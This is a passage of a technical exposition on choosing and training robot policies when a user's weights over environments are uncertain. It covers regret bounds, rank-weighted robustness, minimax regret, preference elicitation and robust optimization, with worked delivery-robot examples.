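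Suppose the developer asks the manager to choose between A and B once a week for eight weeks. One explanation of the answers is that the manager is indifferent and picks at random. Another is that the manager switched from preferring A to preferring B after one of the first seven answers, and each answer matches the current preference with 90% probability. If every switching week is equally likely, four answers of A followed by four of B are about 20 times as probable under the second explanation. Answers that alternate, starting with A, are about 11 times as probable under the first. The manager chooses each policy four times in both cases, so the developer couldn't distinguish the cases from the totals alone.

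Relying only on recent answers lets a developer respond faster when a manager's weights change, but it also makes random variation easier to mistake for a change. In an earlier example, a manager with steady weights picked B over A only 59% of the time. If asked five times, that manager has about a one-in-three chance of picking A at least three times. The developer should therefore include some comparisons in which the manager used to have a clear preference, since random reversals are less likely there.

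A changed answer may also reflect a temporary situation. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) uses observed choices to learn how a distribution of preferences depends on context. With enough data, a developer could use this approach to check whether the manager prefers B only in the weeks before Christmas. Takeovers on ice provide such data slowly. If the manager sends the robot on only ten icy jobs in every thousand, collecting eight observations on ice takes about 800 jobs. A software update during that time could change the takeover rate, so the developer should repeat a comparison between the same two return profiles before concluding that the manager has changed.

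Several methods can train a policy for changing weights, though the weights apply to objectives such as speed and safety rather than to environments. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) adds the current weights to the state, so the policy chooses actions according to both the situation and the weights. If each kind of ground were treated as an objective, the delivery robot could receive the manager's latest weights at the start of every run without retraining. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* allows the weights to change within a run, for example when safety becomes more important in a risky situation. An adversary chooses the changes and is penalized for abrupt ones. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences*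 keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them only when someone supplies weights. The developer could similarly store the return on each kind of ground separately, so the old measurements would still be useful after the manager's weights changed.

These methods still need a source for the new weights. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as unknown and changing, and updates a probability distribution over them from recent experience. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks, this method did better than fixed-weight methods after a change in objectives. But it used the returns on the different objectives as evidence, so the experiments don't show whether a developer could detect a change in the manager's weights from takeovers, mode choices or complaints.

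## How much is lost when the weights are wrong?

Suppose the manager's true weights are 0.4 on dry ground, 0.3 on wet ground and 0.3 on ice, but the developer never asks for them. The developer uses the frequencies (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) instead and ships policy A. Under the manager's weights, A scores 57, B scores 65 and C scores 58.5, so the manager loses 8 points per run. This loss is called the regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the shipped one, both calculated with the user's true weights. Equal weights would also have been wrong, but the manager would have lost nothing because they lead to B.

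### A limit on the loss

Write $w_i$ for the true weights, $\hat w_i$ for the weights the developer assumed, and $d_i$ for the best policy's return in environment $i$ minus the shipped policy's return there. The regret is then

$$\sum_i w_i d_i=\sum_i(w_i-\hat w_i)\,d_i+\sum_i\hat w_i d_i$$

The last sum can't be positive, because the developer shipped the policy that scores highest by the assumed weights. Since both sets of weights sum to 1, any weight missing from some environments is sitting on others. The amount of misplaced weight is half the summed absolute error. At worst, all of it sits where $d_i$ is lowest and belongs where $d_i$ is highest, so

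$$\text{regret}\le\tfrac12\sum_i|w_i-\hat w_i|\,\left(\max_i d_i-\min_i d_i\right)$$

In the example, dry ground has 0.30 too much weight, while wet ground has 0.05 too little and ice 0.25 too little, so the misplaced weight is 0.30. Compared with A, B returns 10 less on dry ground, 10 more on wet ground and 30 more on ice, a range of 40 points. The bound is therefore 0.30 × 40 = 12, and the actual loss is 8. One point of the four-point gap arises because 0.05 of the misplaced weight belonged on wet ground rather than ice. The other three are A's lead over B under the assumed weights, which the bound ignores.

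A developer who doesn't know which policy is best can calculate the bound for each rival policy and subtract the shipped policy's lead over that rival. If up to 0.30 of the weight is misplaced, A can lose at most 12 − 3 = 9 points to B and 22.5 − 18.75 = 3.75 points to C. The same calculation can show that a choice is safe. Under equal weights, B leads A by 10 points and C by 5, with spreads of 40 and 35. No rival can overtake B unless more than 5/35 (0.14) of the weight is misplaced. In the example, equal weights misplace only 0.07.

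We can use this to judge how much the biases in people's answers matter. In the earlier trade-off question, a manager who stopped at 30 instead of 37 misplaced 0.07 of the weight. That mistake can lose at most 2.8 points in a choice between A and B, however badly it distorts the individual weights.

### Where the loss begins

With only three policies to choose from, many errors cost nothing. Suppose the true weight on ice is 0.30, and dry and wet ground share the rest in the ratio 70 to 25. If the developer gets only the weight on ice wrong, the losses are as follows:

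| Assumed weight on ice | Policy shipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 5.7 |
| 0.13 | A | 5.7 |
| 0.14 | B | 0 |
| 0.53 | B | 0 |
| 0.54 | C | 7.7 |

The developer can overestimate the weight on ice by 0.23 without any loss, but estimating it as 0.13 instead of 0.14 loses 5.7 points. The loss jumps like this at a switching point, where two policies are equally good under the assumed weights. Between switching points, a more accurate weight doesn't help, because it leads to the same policy.

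If instead the policy is fixed at A and the manager's true weight on ice varies, A loses nothing while that weight is below 0.136. Above that, the loss grows by about a third of a point for every extra 0.01, so it is only half a point when the true weight is 0.15. Choosing the wrong side of a switching point causes a large loss only when the true weight is far from that point.

A developer with hundreds of candidate policies has many more switching points, but neighboring policies then tend to be more alike, so each wrong switch usually loses less.

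### Training for the wrong weights

If the developer trains a policy for the assumed weights, almost any error can change the result. The robot with an adjustable speed $s$, from the section on caution, illustrates this. It loses $100(1-s)^2$ points on dry ground and $100s^2$ on ice, and with a weight of $w$ on ice the best speed is $1-w$. If the developer assumes $\hat w$ instead and sets the speed to $1-\hat w$, the regret is

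$$100\left[(1-w)\hat w^2+w(1-\hat w)^2\right]-100\,w(1-w)=100(\hat w-w)^2$$

If the true weight is 0.30, assuming 0.20 loses 1 point and assuming 0.05 loses 6.25. Every error now causes some loss, but small errors cause very little. The general bound is $200(\hat w-w)^2$, twice the actual loss. It shrinks with the square of the error because a smaller error also makes the two policies more alike.

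This depends on the trade-off being smooth. If the robot can only run or shuffle, with nothing useful in between, a small change in the weights can still switch it from one to the other.

The regret bound also grows by $\eta$ if the trained policy scores $\eta$ below the best possible under the assumed weights. In You et al.'s Half Cheetah experiment, average returns varied between random seeds by about 5% of the mean, even with the weights held constant. When the variation is that large, training several times and keeping the best policy may help the user more than refining a nearly correct weight.

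### A wrong degree of caution

For rank weights, the same argument works with ranks in place of environments. Let $q^*(u)$ and $\hat q(u)$ be the returns at rank $u$ of the best policy and the shipped one, each sorted from worst to best. If the user's preference function is $W$ and the developer assumed $\hat W$, then

$$\text{regret}\le\tfrac12\int_0^1|W(u)-\hat W(u)|\,du\;\times\;\text{spread of }\left[q^*(u)-\hat q(u)\right]$$

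This compares one policy's worst return with the other's worst return, even if they occur on different ground.

In the one-number family, the misplaced weight has a simple form. If $r$ is the larger value of $k+1$ divided by the smaller, the misplaced weight is

$$r^{-1/(r-1)}\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

The share of weight misplaced by an error in $k$ depends only on the ratio between the true and mistaken values of $k+1$. Confusing $k=0$ with $k=1$ misplaces a quarter of the weight, as does confusing 10 with 21, while confusing 20 with 21 misplaces less than 0.02 of it. The manager who matched the uneven robot with a constant return of 70 on one day and 50 on another implied a $k$ of 2.4 and then 5.6, which moved nearly a quarter of the weight.

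For policies A, B and C, the losses are:

| Developer assumes | Ships | User's $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=21$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | A | 0 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 30.4 |
| $k=1$ or $k=5$ | B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| $k=21$ | C | 18.8 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 0 |

Confusing 0 with 1 loses about 2 points here, although the bound allows a loss of 10. The largest losses occur when the developer treats a very cautious user as indifferent to risk, or an indifferent user as very cautious.

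Both bounds assume that the developer uses the right kind of weights. In the town with gravel and ice, a manager with fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7 wants policy E, which scores 68. A developer who assumes rank weights with $k=1$ ships F, which scores 55. The 13-point loss comes from using the wrong kind of weights, so a more accurate $k$ can't remove it.

### Wrong frequencies

Theorem 3 of You et al. assumes that the developer has the user's exact preference function $W$ but an inaccurate environment distribution, so it gives no guarantee about wrong preferences. The inaccuracy is measured by total variation distance, which is essentially the share of runs that would have to move between environments to correct the distribution. If that distance is at most of order $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of quantities that vary, the best policy for the inaccurate distribution is within $\varepsilon$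 of the best possible User-Oriented Robustness (UOR).

When ten quantities vary, halving the permitted loss requires a distribution about a thousand times as accurate. This demanding condition comes from a special case in the proof, where $W$ puts a nonzero share of the weight on the single worst environment, as max-min robustness does. The developer's distribution must then include some environment within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of the worst one. A region of that width contains a share of runs of order $\varepsilon^d$, so a distribution whose total error is smaller than that share can't leave out the whole region.

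The one-number form of $W$ has no such lump. It never gives a run more than $k+1$ times its frequency, so moving a share $\delta$ of the runs changes any policy's UOR by at most

$$(k+1)\,\delta\times(\text{highest return}-\text{lowest return})$$

The regret is at most twice that. Halving the permitted loss therefore requires only twice the accuracy, however many quantities vary.

The factor $k+1$ still makes wrong frequencies more serious for a cautious user. If ice makes up 10% of the runs instead of 5%, and dry ground 65% instead of 70%, the correct weight on ice for policy A rises from 0.10 to 0.19 at $k=1$, and from 0.68 to 0.90 at $k=21$. An error of 0.05 in the frequency therefore causes an error of 0.09 in the weight at $k=1$ and 0.23 at $k=21$.

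### Why caution makes the scores noisier

Even with the right $k$, the developer has to estimate each policy's score from a limited number of environments. At high $k$, most of them hardly affect the score. A common measure of how many effectively count is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For $n$ environments drawn from the environment distribution, this is about

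$$\frac{n}{\int_0^1 W(x)^2\,dx}=\frac{n(2k+1)}{(k+1)^2}$$

With 100 environments, the effective number is 100 at $k=0$, 75 at $k=1$, 31 at $k=5$ and 9 at $k=21$. Reaching an effective number of 100 at $k=21$ would take about 1,130 environments.

The formula accurately describes the noise from estimating the return in each environment from a few runs. If these errors are equally large and don't change the order of the returns, the error in the UOR is as large as in a plain average of that many environments. The noise from drawing the environments depends on how the bad returns are distributed. If returns are spread evenly between two limits, the standard error at $k=21$ is about half that of the plain average, because no return can fall below the lower limit. If there is a long exponential tail of bad returns, the standard error is about five and a half times that of the plain average.

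Errors that change the order also cause a bias. Suppose a policy's true return is 50 in each of 100 environments, and each estimated return has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. Sorting puts the estimates with the most negative errors at the bottom, where they get the most weight. The estimated UOR is about 44 at $k=1$ and 31 at $k=21$, although the true value is 50 for both. A developer comparing policies could therefore reject one because its returns are harder to estimate. Estimating the order from one set of runs and the returns from another would avoid this bias.

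The results of You and colleagues are consistent with noisier scores at high $k$. Their distribution-based algorithm's scores varied more between seeds, relative to the mean, at $k=21$ than at $k=0$ in five of the six tasks. On Hopper, the standard deviation was 19% of the mean at $k=0$ and 71% at $k=21$. Each seed produces a new policy, so some of that variation must come from differences between the policies.

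### Training for one weighting and testing under another

The direct way to measure how much performance is lost when the weights are wrong is to train a policy for one weighting and score it under another. The tables in You et al. allow a rough version of this test. Domain randomization with a bell curve trains for the average, but they also scored it on the worst tenth of runs. The natural comparison there is UOR training with $k=21$.

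However, the two methods differ in more than their weights, as the results at $k=0$ suggested. The table therefore shows the distribution-based UOR algorithm's lead over domain randomization on both measures.

| Task | Lead in worst tenth, UOR trained with $k=21$ | Lead on average return, UOR trained with $k=0$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.7 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Hopper | 231 | 14 | 217 |
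| Half Cheetah | 540 | 490 | 50 |
| Humanoid | 26.9 | 32.2 | −5.3 |
| Ant | 999 | 918 | 81 |
| Walker 2d | 244 | 258 | −14 |

The first column shows a large gap on every task for a cautious user, but training with the wrong weights probably explains much less of it than that column alone suggests. On four tasks, most or all of the lead is already there when both methods train for the average. Subtracting that lead leaves a large remainder only on Reacher and Hopper, and on Hopper the remainder is smaller than the variation between seeds. The subtraction is crude, because a better training algorithm may not add the same number of points to the average and to the worst tenth.

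A cleaner test would score the UOR policies trained with $k=0$ on the worst tenth of runs, but the tables give each UOR policy's score only at the $k$ it was trained for. The Half Cheetah comparison described earlier uses one algorithm throughout, but it reports normalized differences between groups of runs, not the regret of a user who got the wrong $k$.

### Guarantees for stored policies

Research on transfer between tasks has produced bounds of a similar form. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system whose dynamics stay the same while the weights on features of the reward change. They store the best policies for several sets of weights, along with the amount of each feature that each policy is expected to collect. These amounts are the successor features. When new weights arrive, the system can quickly recalculate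 what every stored policy is worth. At each step it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. The loss compared with the best policy for the new weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|+\epsilon\right)$$

where $w_j$ are the weights already solved, $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector in one step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. A developer who stored policies for weights spread closely over the whole range could therefore limit the loss before meeting any user.

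This bound is numerically much looser than the one at the start of the section. To apply its weight term to the delivery robot, we can replace $\phi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with 114, the length of the longest return profile. The straight-line distance between the true weights and the frequencies is 0.39, so the limit is about 89 points, compared with 12 from the earlier bound. The earlier bound is tighter because it uses the fact that the weights sum to 1 and depends only on the differences between two policies.

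The theorem also carries over to environments only by analogy, because it requires a policy that sees the full state, and the robot can't see the ground. The robot's whole history of observations could serve as the state, but the theorem would then apply to policies with memory, which can partly work out what ground they are on.

In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach four of 12 targets. Its performance also improved on the other eight, for which it had no trained policy. This shows that stored policies can be useful for a weighting that nobody trained for. However, the weights in this experiment selected a target and didn't balance one environment against another.

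A later version of the bound covers rewards that no set of weights fits exactly. According to *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), it adds a term for the distance between the actual reward and the closest one the features can represent. The same applies to a user whose preferences only roughly follow fixed weights. If the weighted score is off by up to $\eta$ for every policy, even the best-fitting weights can select a policy that is up to $2\eta$ worse for the user than the best one.

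*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also allows the dynamics to change. Its bound adds terms for the mismatch between the stored policies' original dynamics and the new ones, and reduces to the earlier bound when there is no mismatch. The new terms grow so quickly that the bound is uninformative for most practical changes in friction or load. With $\gamma=0.99$, and with features and weights of length at most 1, no policy can lose more than 200 points, but one of the terms exceeds 200 once the next-state probabilities differ by a total of about 0.0001. The developer of the delivery robot can avoid these terms by running every stored policy in every environment and measuring its return.

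Their experiment is more informative about wrong weights. An agent moved through a small grid where its steps sometimes slipped sideways and each step carried a penalty. The researchers trained it on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty, then tested it on 620 combinations, telling it the true values each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of cases on average, compared with 86.7% to 91.3% for three alternative methods. One alternative, trained with varying slipperiness but a constant penalty, had the largest average error in its value estimates (0.263, against 0.063 for the full method) but came second in choosing actions. Errors in value estimates do harm only when they change which action looks best, and the same is true of errors in the weights and the choice of policy.

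### Are equal weights good enough?

Equal weights can be set without asking the user anything, and they do surprisingly well in one well-known line of research. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports an attempt to predict how faculty members would rate 111 psychology students from their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. When the three predictors were put on a common scale and weighted equally, the predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings (1 would be perfect). Weights fitted statistically to half the students reached 0.38 on new cases. The admissions committee's ratings reached 0.19, though only 23 students had ratings on a comparable scale.

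The fitted weights did worse because they partly reflected chance patterns in the data. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. By analogy, a developer might need 45 to 60 answers to fit weights for three kinds of ground, although the number also depends on how informative the questions are.

Dawes also describes evidence for fitting weights to an expert's judgments. The resulting formula usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did, probably because it applied the same weights every time. Bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies appeared to be an exception, but a reanalysis with rescaled financial ratios reversed that result. A formula fitted to the manager's choices might similarly be more consistent than the manager. However, no later event reveals the manager's true weights, so the fitted weights can't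 be checked the way a loan officer's predictions can.

How well equal weights work also depends on how the predictors are related. Dawes requires that a higher value of each predictor goes with a higher outcome. Good students also tend to do well on several measures at once, so different weights produce similar rankings. Suppose three equally variable measures have true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation between the true score and the equally weighted score is 0.96 if every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.5, 0.85 if the measures are uncorrelated, and 0.52 if every pair has a correlation of −0.4.

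Return profiles are likely to resemble the last case. The developer has discarded every policy that does worse than another on all types of ground, so if one remaining policy does better than another in one environment, it must do worse in a different one. Among A, B and C, returns on dry ground and on ice have a correlation of −0.93. In the town with gravel and ice, policies D and E both score 60 by equal weights, but they are worth 52 and 68 to a manager with weights of 0.3 on gravel and 0.7 on ice. A developer who breaks the tie with a coin toss has an even chance of choosing D, which is worth 16 points less to the manager.

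The evidence for equal weights is also weaker for choosing between options than for prediction. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* reported poor results for equal weights when choosing between options.

For the delivery robot, equal weights do well mainly because they lead to the compromise policy, B. B loses an average of 1.7 points over all possible sets of true weights, while a policy chosen with randomly drawn weights loses 4.2. But a manager who puts 0.90 of the weight on dry ground, 0.08 on wet and 0.02 on ice would lose 7.6 points by getting B instead of A.

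The result also depends on what the developer counts as one environment. If the developer splits ice into snow, slush and black ice, with the same returns on all three, equal weights put 0.6 of the total on frozen ground, and C beats B by 57 to 54. The manager from the start of this section, whose true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, would then get C and lose 6.5 points.

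## What should the developer do while the weights remain uncertain?

The firm wants its robot on Monday. After talking to the manager, the developer still thinks any of three sets of weights could be right. The table shows each policy's score under each set, followed by its regret.

| Weights on dry, wet, icy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 78.5, regret 0 | 75.5, regret 3 | 59.75, regret 18.75 |
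| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 57, regret 8 | 65, regret 0 | 58.5, regret 6.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 36, regret 21 | 54, regret 3 | 57, regret 0 |
| Lowest score | 36 | 54 | **57** |
| Largest regret | 21 | **3** | 18.75 |

The developer could ship the policy with the best guaranteed score. That is C, which scores at least 57 whichever weights are right. Or the developer could ship the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and it picks B, which is never more than 3 points behind the best policy. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of possible weights, the rule picks the policy that attains

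$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\left[\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-V_w(\pi)\right]$$

The two rules select different policies because all three policies score badly when most of the weight is on ice. This lowers B's guaranteed score, although the best policy for those weights would score only 3 points higher than B. To get those 3 points, the developer would give up 15.75 points under the first set of weights. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalizes a policy under some set of preferences only if another policy does better under the same preferences.

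Minimax regret has its own drawback, since its choice can depend on policies that nobody ships. Suppose the developer adds G, a very fast policy that returns 135 on dry ground, 20 on wet and 0 on ice. G would score 99.5 under the first set of weights, so B's largest regret rises to 24, while A's stays at 21 and G's is 26. The rule now picks A, even though A and B have not changed.

### If the developer can put odds on the weights

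Neither rule takes account of how likely each set of weights is. If the developer gives set $w_j$ the probability $q_j$, a policy's expected score is

$$\sum_j q_j V_{w_j}(\pi)=V_{\bar w}(\pi),\qquad \bar w=\sum_j q_j w_j$$

With fixed weights, then, the choice depends only on their means. If the three sets are equally likely, the mean weights are 0.43 on dry ground, 0.25 on wet and 0.32 on ice, and B scores highest, at 64.8. If the developer is 90% sure of the first set and divides the rest equally, A wins by 75.3 to 73.9. A is ahead whenever the first set has a probability above about 81%. Minimax regret would still pick B, because it ignores how likely each set is.

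A developer who keeps only the average weights can't work out how much another question would help. Suppose one developer is certain that the weights are 0.43, 0.25 and 0.32, and another thinks the three sets are equally likely. Both should ship B today, but only the second could gain from asking more questions. If that developer found out the true weights and shipped the best policy for them, the expected score would rise from 64.8 to 66.8. Asking only whether the manager prefers A to B would gain 1 of those 2 points. The developer should therefore keep the whole distribution until the questions are over, and average only when choosing which policy to ship.

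For rank weights, the developer has to average the preference functions rather than the values of $k$. For the manager whose $k$ was 0 in half of all weeks and 21 in the other half, B was the best policy on average, but the average $k$ of 10.5 would lead the developer to choose C.

### Asking the question that cuts the regret

Minimax regret can also guide the developer's choice of questions. Before the manager has said anything, B's regret could be as high as 15 points, A's 45 and C's 30. The score is linear in the weights, so the developer only has to check the extreme cases, in which one kind of ground has all the weight. If 15 points is too much, the developer needs a question whose answer will reduce the maximum regret.

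Regan and Boutilier work with unknown rewards. Each combination of a situation and an action has a reward that the developer knows only to lie between two bounds. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret, given the current bounds.
2. Find the rival policy and the rewards that would produce that regret.
3. For each unknown reward, multiply the width of its range by how often the chosen policy or its rival collects it. Take the reward with the largest product and ask whether it is above the middle of its range.
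4. Narrow the range according to the answer, and stop when the largest regret is acceptable.

The yes-or-no question in step 3 is called a bound query. A simpler strategy would always ask about the reward with the widest range, but that can waste questions on rewards that neither policy collects.

The idea carries over to environments because a policy's score is linear in the importance of each kind of ground, just as it is linear in the rewards. Step 3 needs to change because every policy runs on every kind of ground, so how much a weight matters depends on how far two policies' returns differ on that ground. If all the policies returned 50 on gravel, the weight on gravel would not affect the choice.

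Asking about the middle of the range may also be unhelpful. Suppose the developer knows that dry and wet ground matter equally, and that a point of return on ice matters between 1 and 25 times as much as a point on either. Measured in points on dry ground, the largest regrets are 35.25 for A, 3 for B and 18.75 for C. If the developer asks whether ice matters at least 13 times as much, B remains the choice whatever the manager answers. A better question is whether the manager prefers A or B, which amounts to asking whether ice matters more than three times as much. If the manager prefers A, the developer can ship A with no regret. If the manager prefers B, B's largest regret falls to 2.25.

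Regan and Boutilier tested their procedure on 20 small random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions were needed to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range gave more information about the preferences, cutting the total width to 16%, but reduced the regret more slowly.

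A larger test concerned two computer servers that share three units of resource as demand changes, with 900 combinations of situation and action. The largest regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered only 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when the researchers chose policies and questions by the guaranteed score.

In both tests, a program answered from a known reward function and never made a mistake. A mistake would matter because each answer permanently discards part of the range. If a manager wrongly says that ice matters less than three times as much, no later question can restore the true value, and the calculated regret may reach zero while the real regret doesn't. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers for later work. They also expect people to find comparing whole policies demanding, even though it doesn't require giving numbers.

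The developer can also question the manager during training. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) presents an algorithm for cases where a tutor can rank rewards but not measure them. The algorithm asks the tutor to compare sequences of rewards while it searches for the best policy. A developer who did this with the manager would need the manager to be available throughout training.

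### How many policies could be best?

To calculate a policy's regret, the developer has to know the alternatives to it. This is easy if the only policies are A, B and C, but a developer who can still train new ones has to consider every policy that would be best under some possible weights. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these the nondominated policies and gives an algorithm that finds all of them in small problems.

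Their number depends mostly on how many preference numbers are unknown. With two unknown numbers, going from 4 situations to 64 raised the average count only from about 3 to 11. In another set of problems, all with 64 situations, the researchers varied the number of unknowns:

| Unknown preference numbers | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
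| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

In the robot example, each kind of ground adds an unknown weight. Splitting wet ground into drizzle, steady rain and downpour would therefore lengthen the calculation as well as distort the manager's answers.

A small selection of these policies does nearly as well. Suppose that under any possible weights, the best policy in the selection scores at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy overall. Regan and Boutilier prove that a developer who considers only the rivals in the selection will choose a policy whose largest regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the smallest possible. In problems with 256 situations and six unknown numbers, using 500 policies brought the error in the calculated regret below 2%. Finding those 500 took under two hours, and the developer would do it only once, before meeting any user.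 After that, each regret calculation took less than half a second, which is fast enough for a conversation with the user.

The times would be much longer for the delivery robot. In these problems, the program knew the exact dynamics and could compute the best policy for given rewards directly. A developer who needs a full training run for each candidate can try far fewer than 500 candidates.

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) reduces the burden by changing the selection as answers come in. Its example is a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing hands. The system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. Someone has to say how bad an intrusive prompt is compared with a delay, and the model has 12 such unknowns.

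To keep each calculation under a second, the program stored less than 5% of the nondominated policies. While waiting for each answer, which might take a person ten seconds, it dropped policies that previous answers had ruled out and added new ones. About 12 questions reduced the upper limit on regret to 20% of its starting value, and about 60 were enough to find the best policy. When the stored policies never changed, reaching 20% took almost 35 questions, and the limit stopped falling at about 18%. The paper reports no trial with real caregivers, but 12 questions seems a reasonable number to ask one, while 60 would be a lot.

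### Keeping every degree of caution that fits the answers

Research on risk has mostly used the guaranteed score instead of regret. In preference robust optimization, the analyst keeps every risk measure that is consistent with what is known about a person. The analyst then picks the option that does best under the least favorable measure. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining measures, the chosen policy attains

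$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{R}}\;\rho(\pi)$$

There are several ways to build the set. *Minimizing Risk Exposure When the Choice of a Risk Measure Is Ambiguous* (Delage and Li, 2017) includes all convex risk measures, including spectral ones, that fit the known preferences. *Robust Spectral Risk Optimization When Information on Risk Spectrum Is Incomplete* (Wang and Xu, 2020) includes every spectrum within a certain distance of a best guess at the person's spectrum. *Robust spectral risk optimization when the subjective risk aversion is ambiguous* (Xu and Guo, 2022) selects spectra using the person's choices between pairs of options. These definitions apply directly to User-Oriented Robustness because it is a spectral risk measure, although the methods weren't designed for training policies.

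Suppose the developer knows only that the manager's $k$ is between 0 and 21. Raising $k$ moves weight to worse environments, so it never raises a policy's score. Preference robust optimization therefore scores every policy at $k=21$ and picks C. In effect, it treats every manager as the most cautious person who fits the answers. A manager with $k=1$ would lose 12.5 points from this choice. Minimax regret over the same range picks B, which loses at most 6.9 points. If the set of candidate spectra contains every possible spectrum, preference robust optimization becomes max-min robustness, the rule that You and colleagues wanted to replace.

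One answer from the manager can help the developer a lot. If the manager prefers B to C, B scores at least as well as C under every remaining measure, so the developer can drop C.

The developer can apply the same caution during training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the stated reward is a proxy for the true one, and that they know how strongly the two correlate on the behavior of an existing reference policy. They then train for the worst reward with that correlation. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad where the reference policy never goes, so the training penalizes departures from familiar behavior, and the penalty grows as the correlation weakens. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which is close to the robot's case if each kind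 of ground is a feature. In five simulated settings, they report better worst-case results than with an earlier method that also keeps the policy near the reference. They didn't test uncertain weights over environments.

### Making the worst case less extreme

The set of possible preferences can stay large long after the developer has a good estimate. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this for utility functions, which describe how much each outcome is worth to a person. The program asks the person to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, and each answer rules out some of the possible functions. It then picks a next question that aims to divide the remaining set through the middle.

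| Questions answered | Error of the central estimate | Widest remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

After 50 answers, the central estimate of the user's utility function was good, but for at least one outcome the possible utilities still covered 42% of the scale from 0 to 1. A method that plans for the worst of the possible utility functions may therefore be planning for someone quite unlike the person who gave the answers.

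Zhang and colleagues limit how far the worst-case utility function can move from the central one. In one version, only some parts of the function can move, and the others stay at their central values. In the other, every part can move, but most only over a fraction of their original range. A single number sets how strict the limit is. Their simulated investor received a higher guaranteed value as the limit tightened, but that alone isn't evidence of a better portfolio, because removing possibilities from a set can never lower its worst case.

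The corresponding step for the robot would be to move each of the three sets of weights halfway toward their average. B's guaranteed score is then 59.4 and C's is 57.7, so the developer ships B. However, the smaller set no longer contains the original weights. If the manager's true weight on ice is 0.6, B scores 54, which is below its guaranteed score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller sets may also leave out the true preference. In this example, minimax regret also selects B, without removing any weights from the set.

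*Robust risk measures* (2026) argues that worst-case measures depend too heavily on how large a neighborhood of possibilities the analyst chooses, and replaces the worst evaluation with a weighted average. Under a smoothness condition, the result changes gradually with the neighborhood's size and returns to the original measure as the neighborhood shrinks to nothing. However, someone still has to choose the weights.

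### Leaving the choice to the user

The developer may not have to settle the weights before release. Lizotte (2011), in *Inverse Preference Elicitation*, argues against recommending a single treatment for schizophrenia because patients' preferences differ. He proposes using the trial data to evaluate each treatment under all preferences at once. The developer could similarly hand over all three policies with a note that B is best unless ice matters very little or more than everything else combined. The manager would then only have to recognize which case matches their preference, without putting a number on it.

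For rank weights, a few policies can cover a wide range of users, because only the ratio between values of $k+1$ matters. Suppose the developer trains policies for $k=0$, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so that $k+1$ doubles each time. For any user with $k$ from 0 to 21, the nearest trained policy's $k+1$ is then within a factor of about 1.4 of the user's, and using that policy misplaces at most 0.13 of the weight. Spacing the five values of $k$ evenly, at 0, 5.25, 10.5, 15.75 and 21, would be worse, because the $k+1$ of a user with $k=1$ would differ from the nearest trained value by a factor of 2.

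The developer needs many more policies if each is trained for fixed weights. Covering every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 66 policies for three kinds of ground and 92,378 for ten. Most of these would be nearly the same, but the developer can't know beforehand which ones.

A single policy that takes the weights or $k$ as an input avoids the separate training runs. Hwang and colleagues' household robot worked this way. During training, the program draws a new value of the input for each episode and scores the episode by that value. After release, the manager can change the input without retraining the policy.

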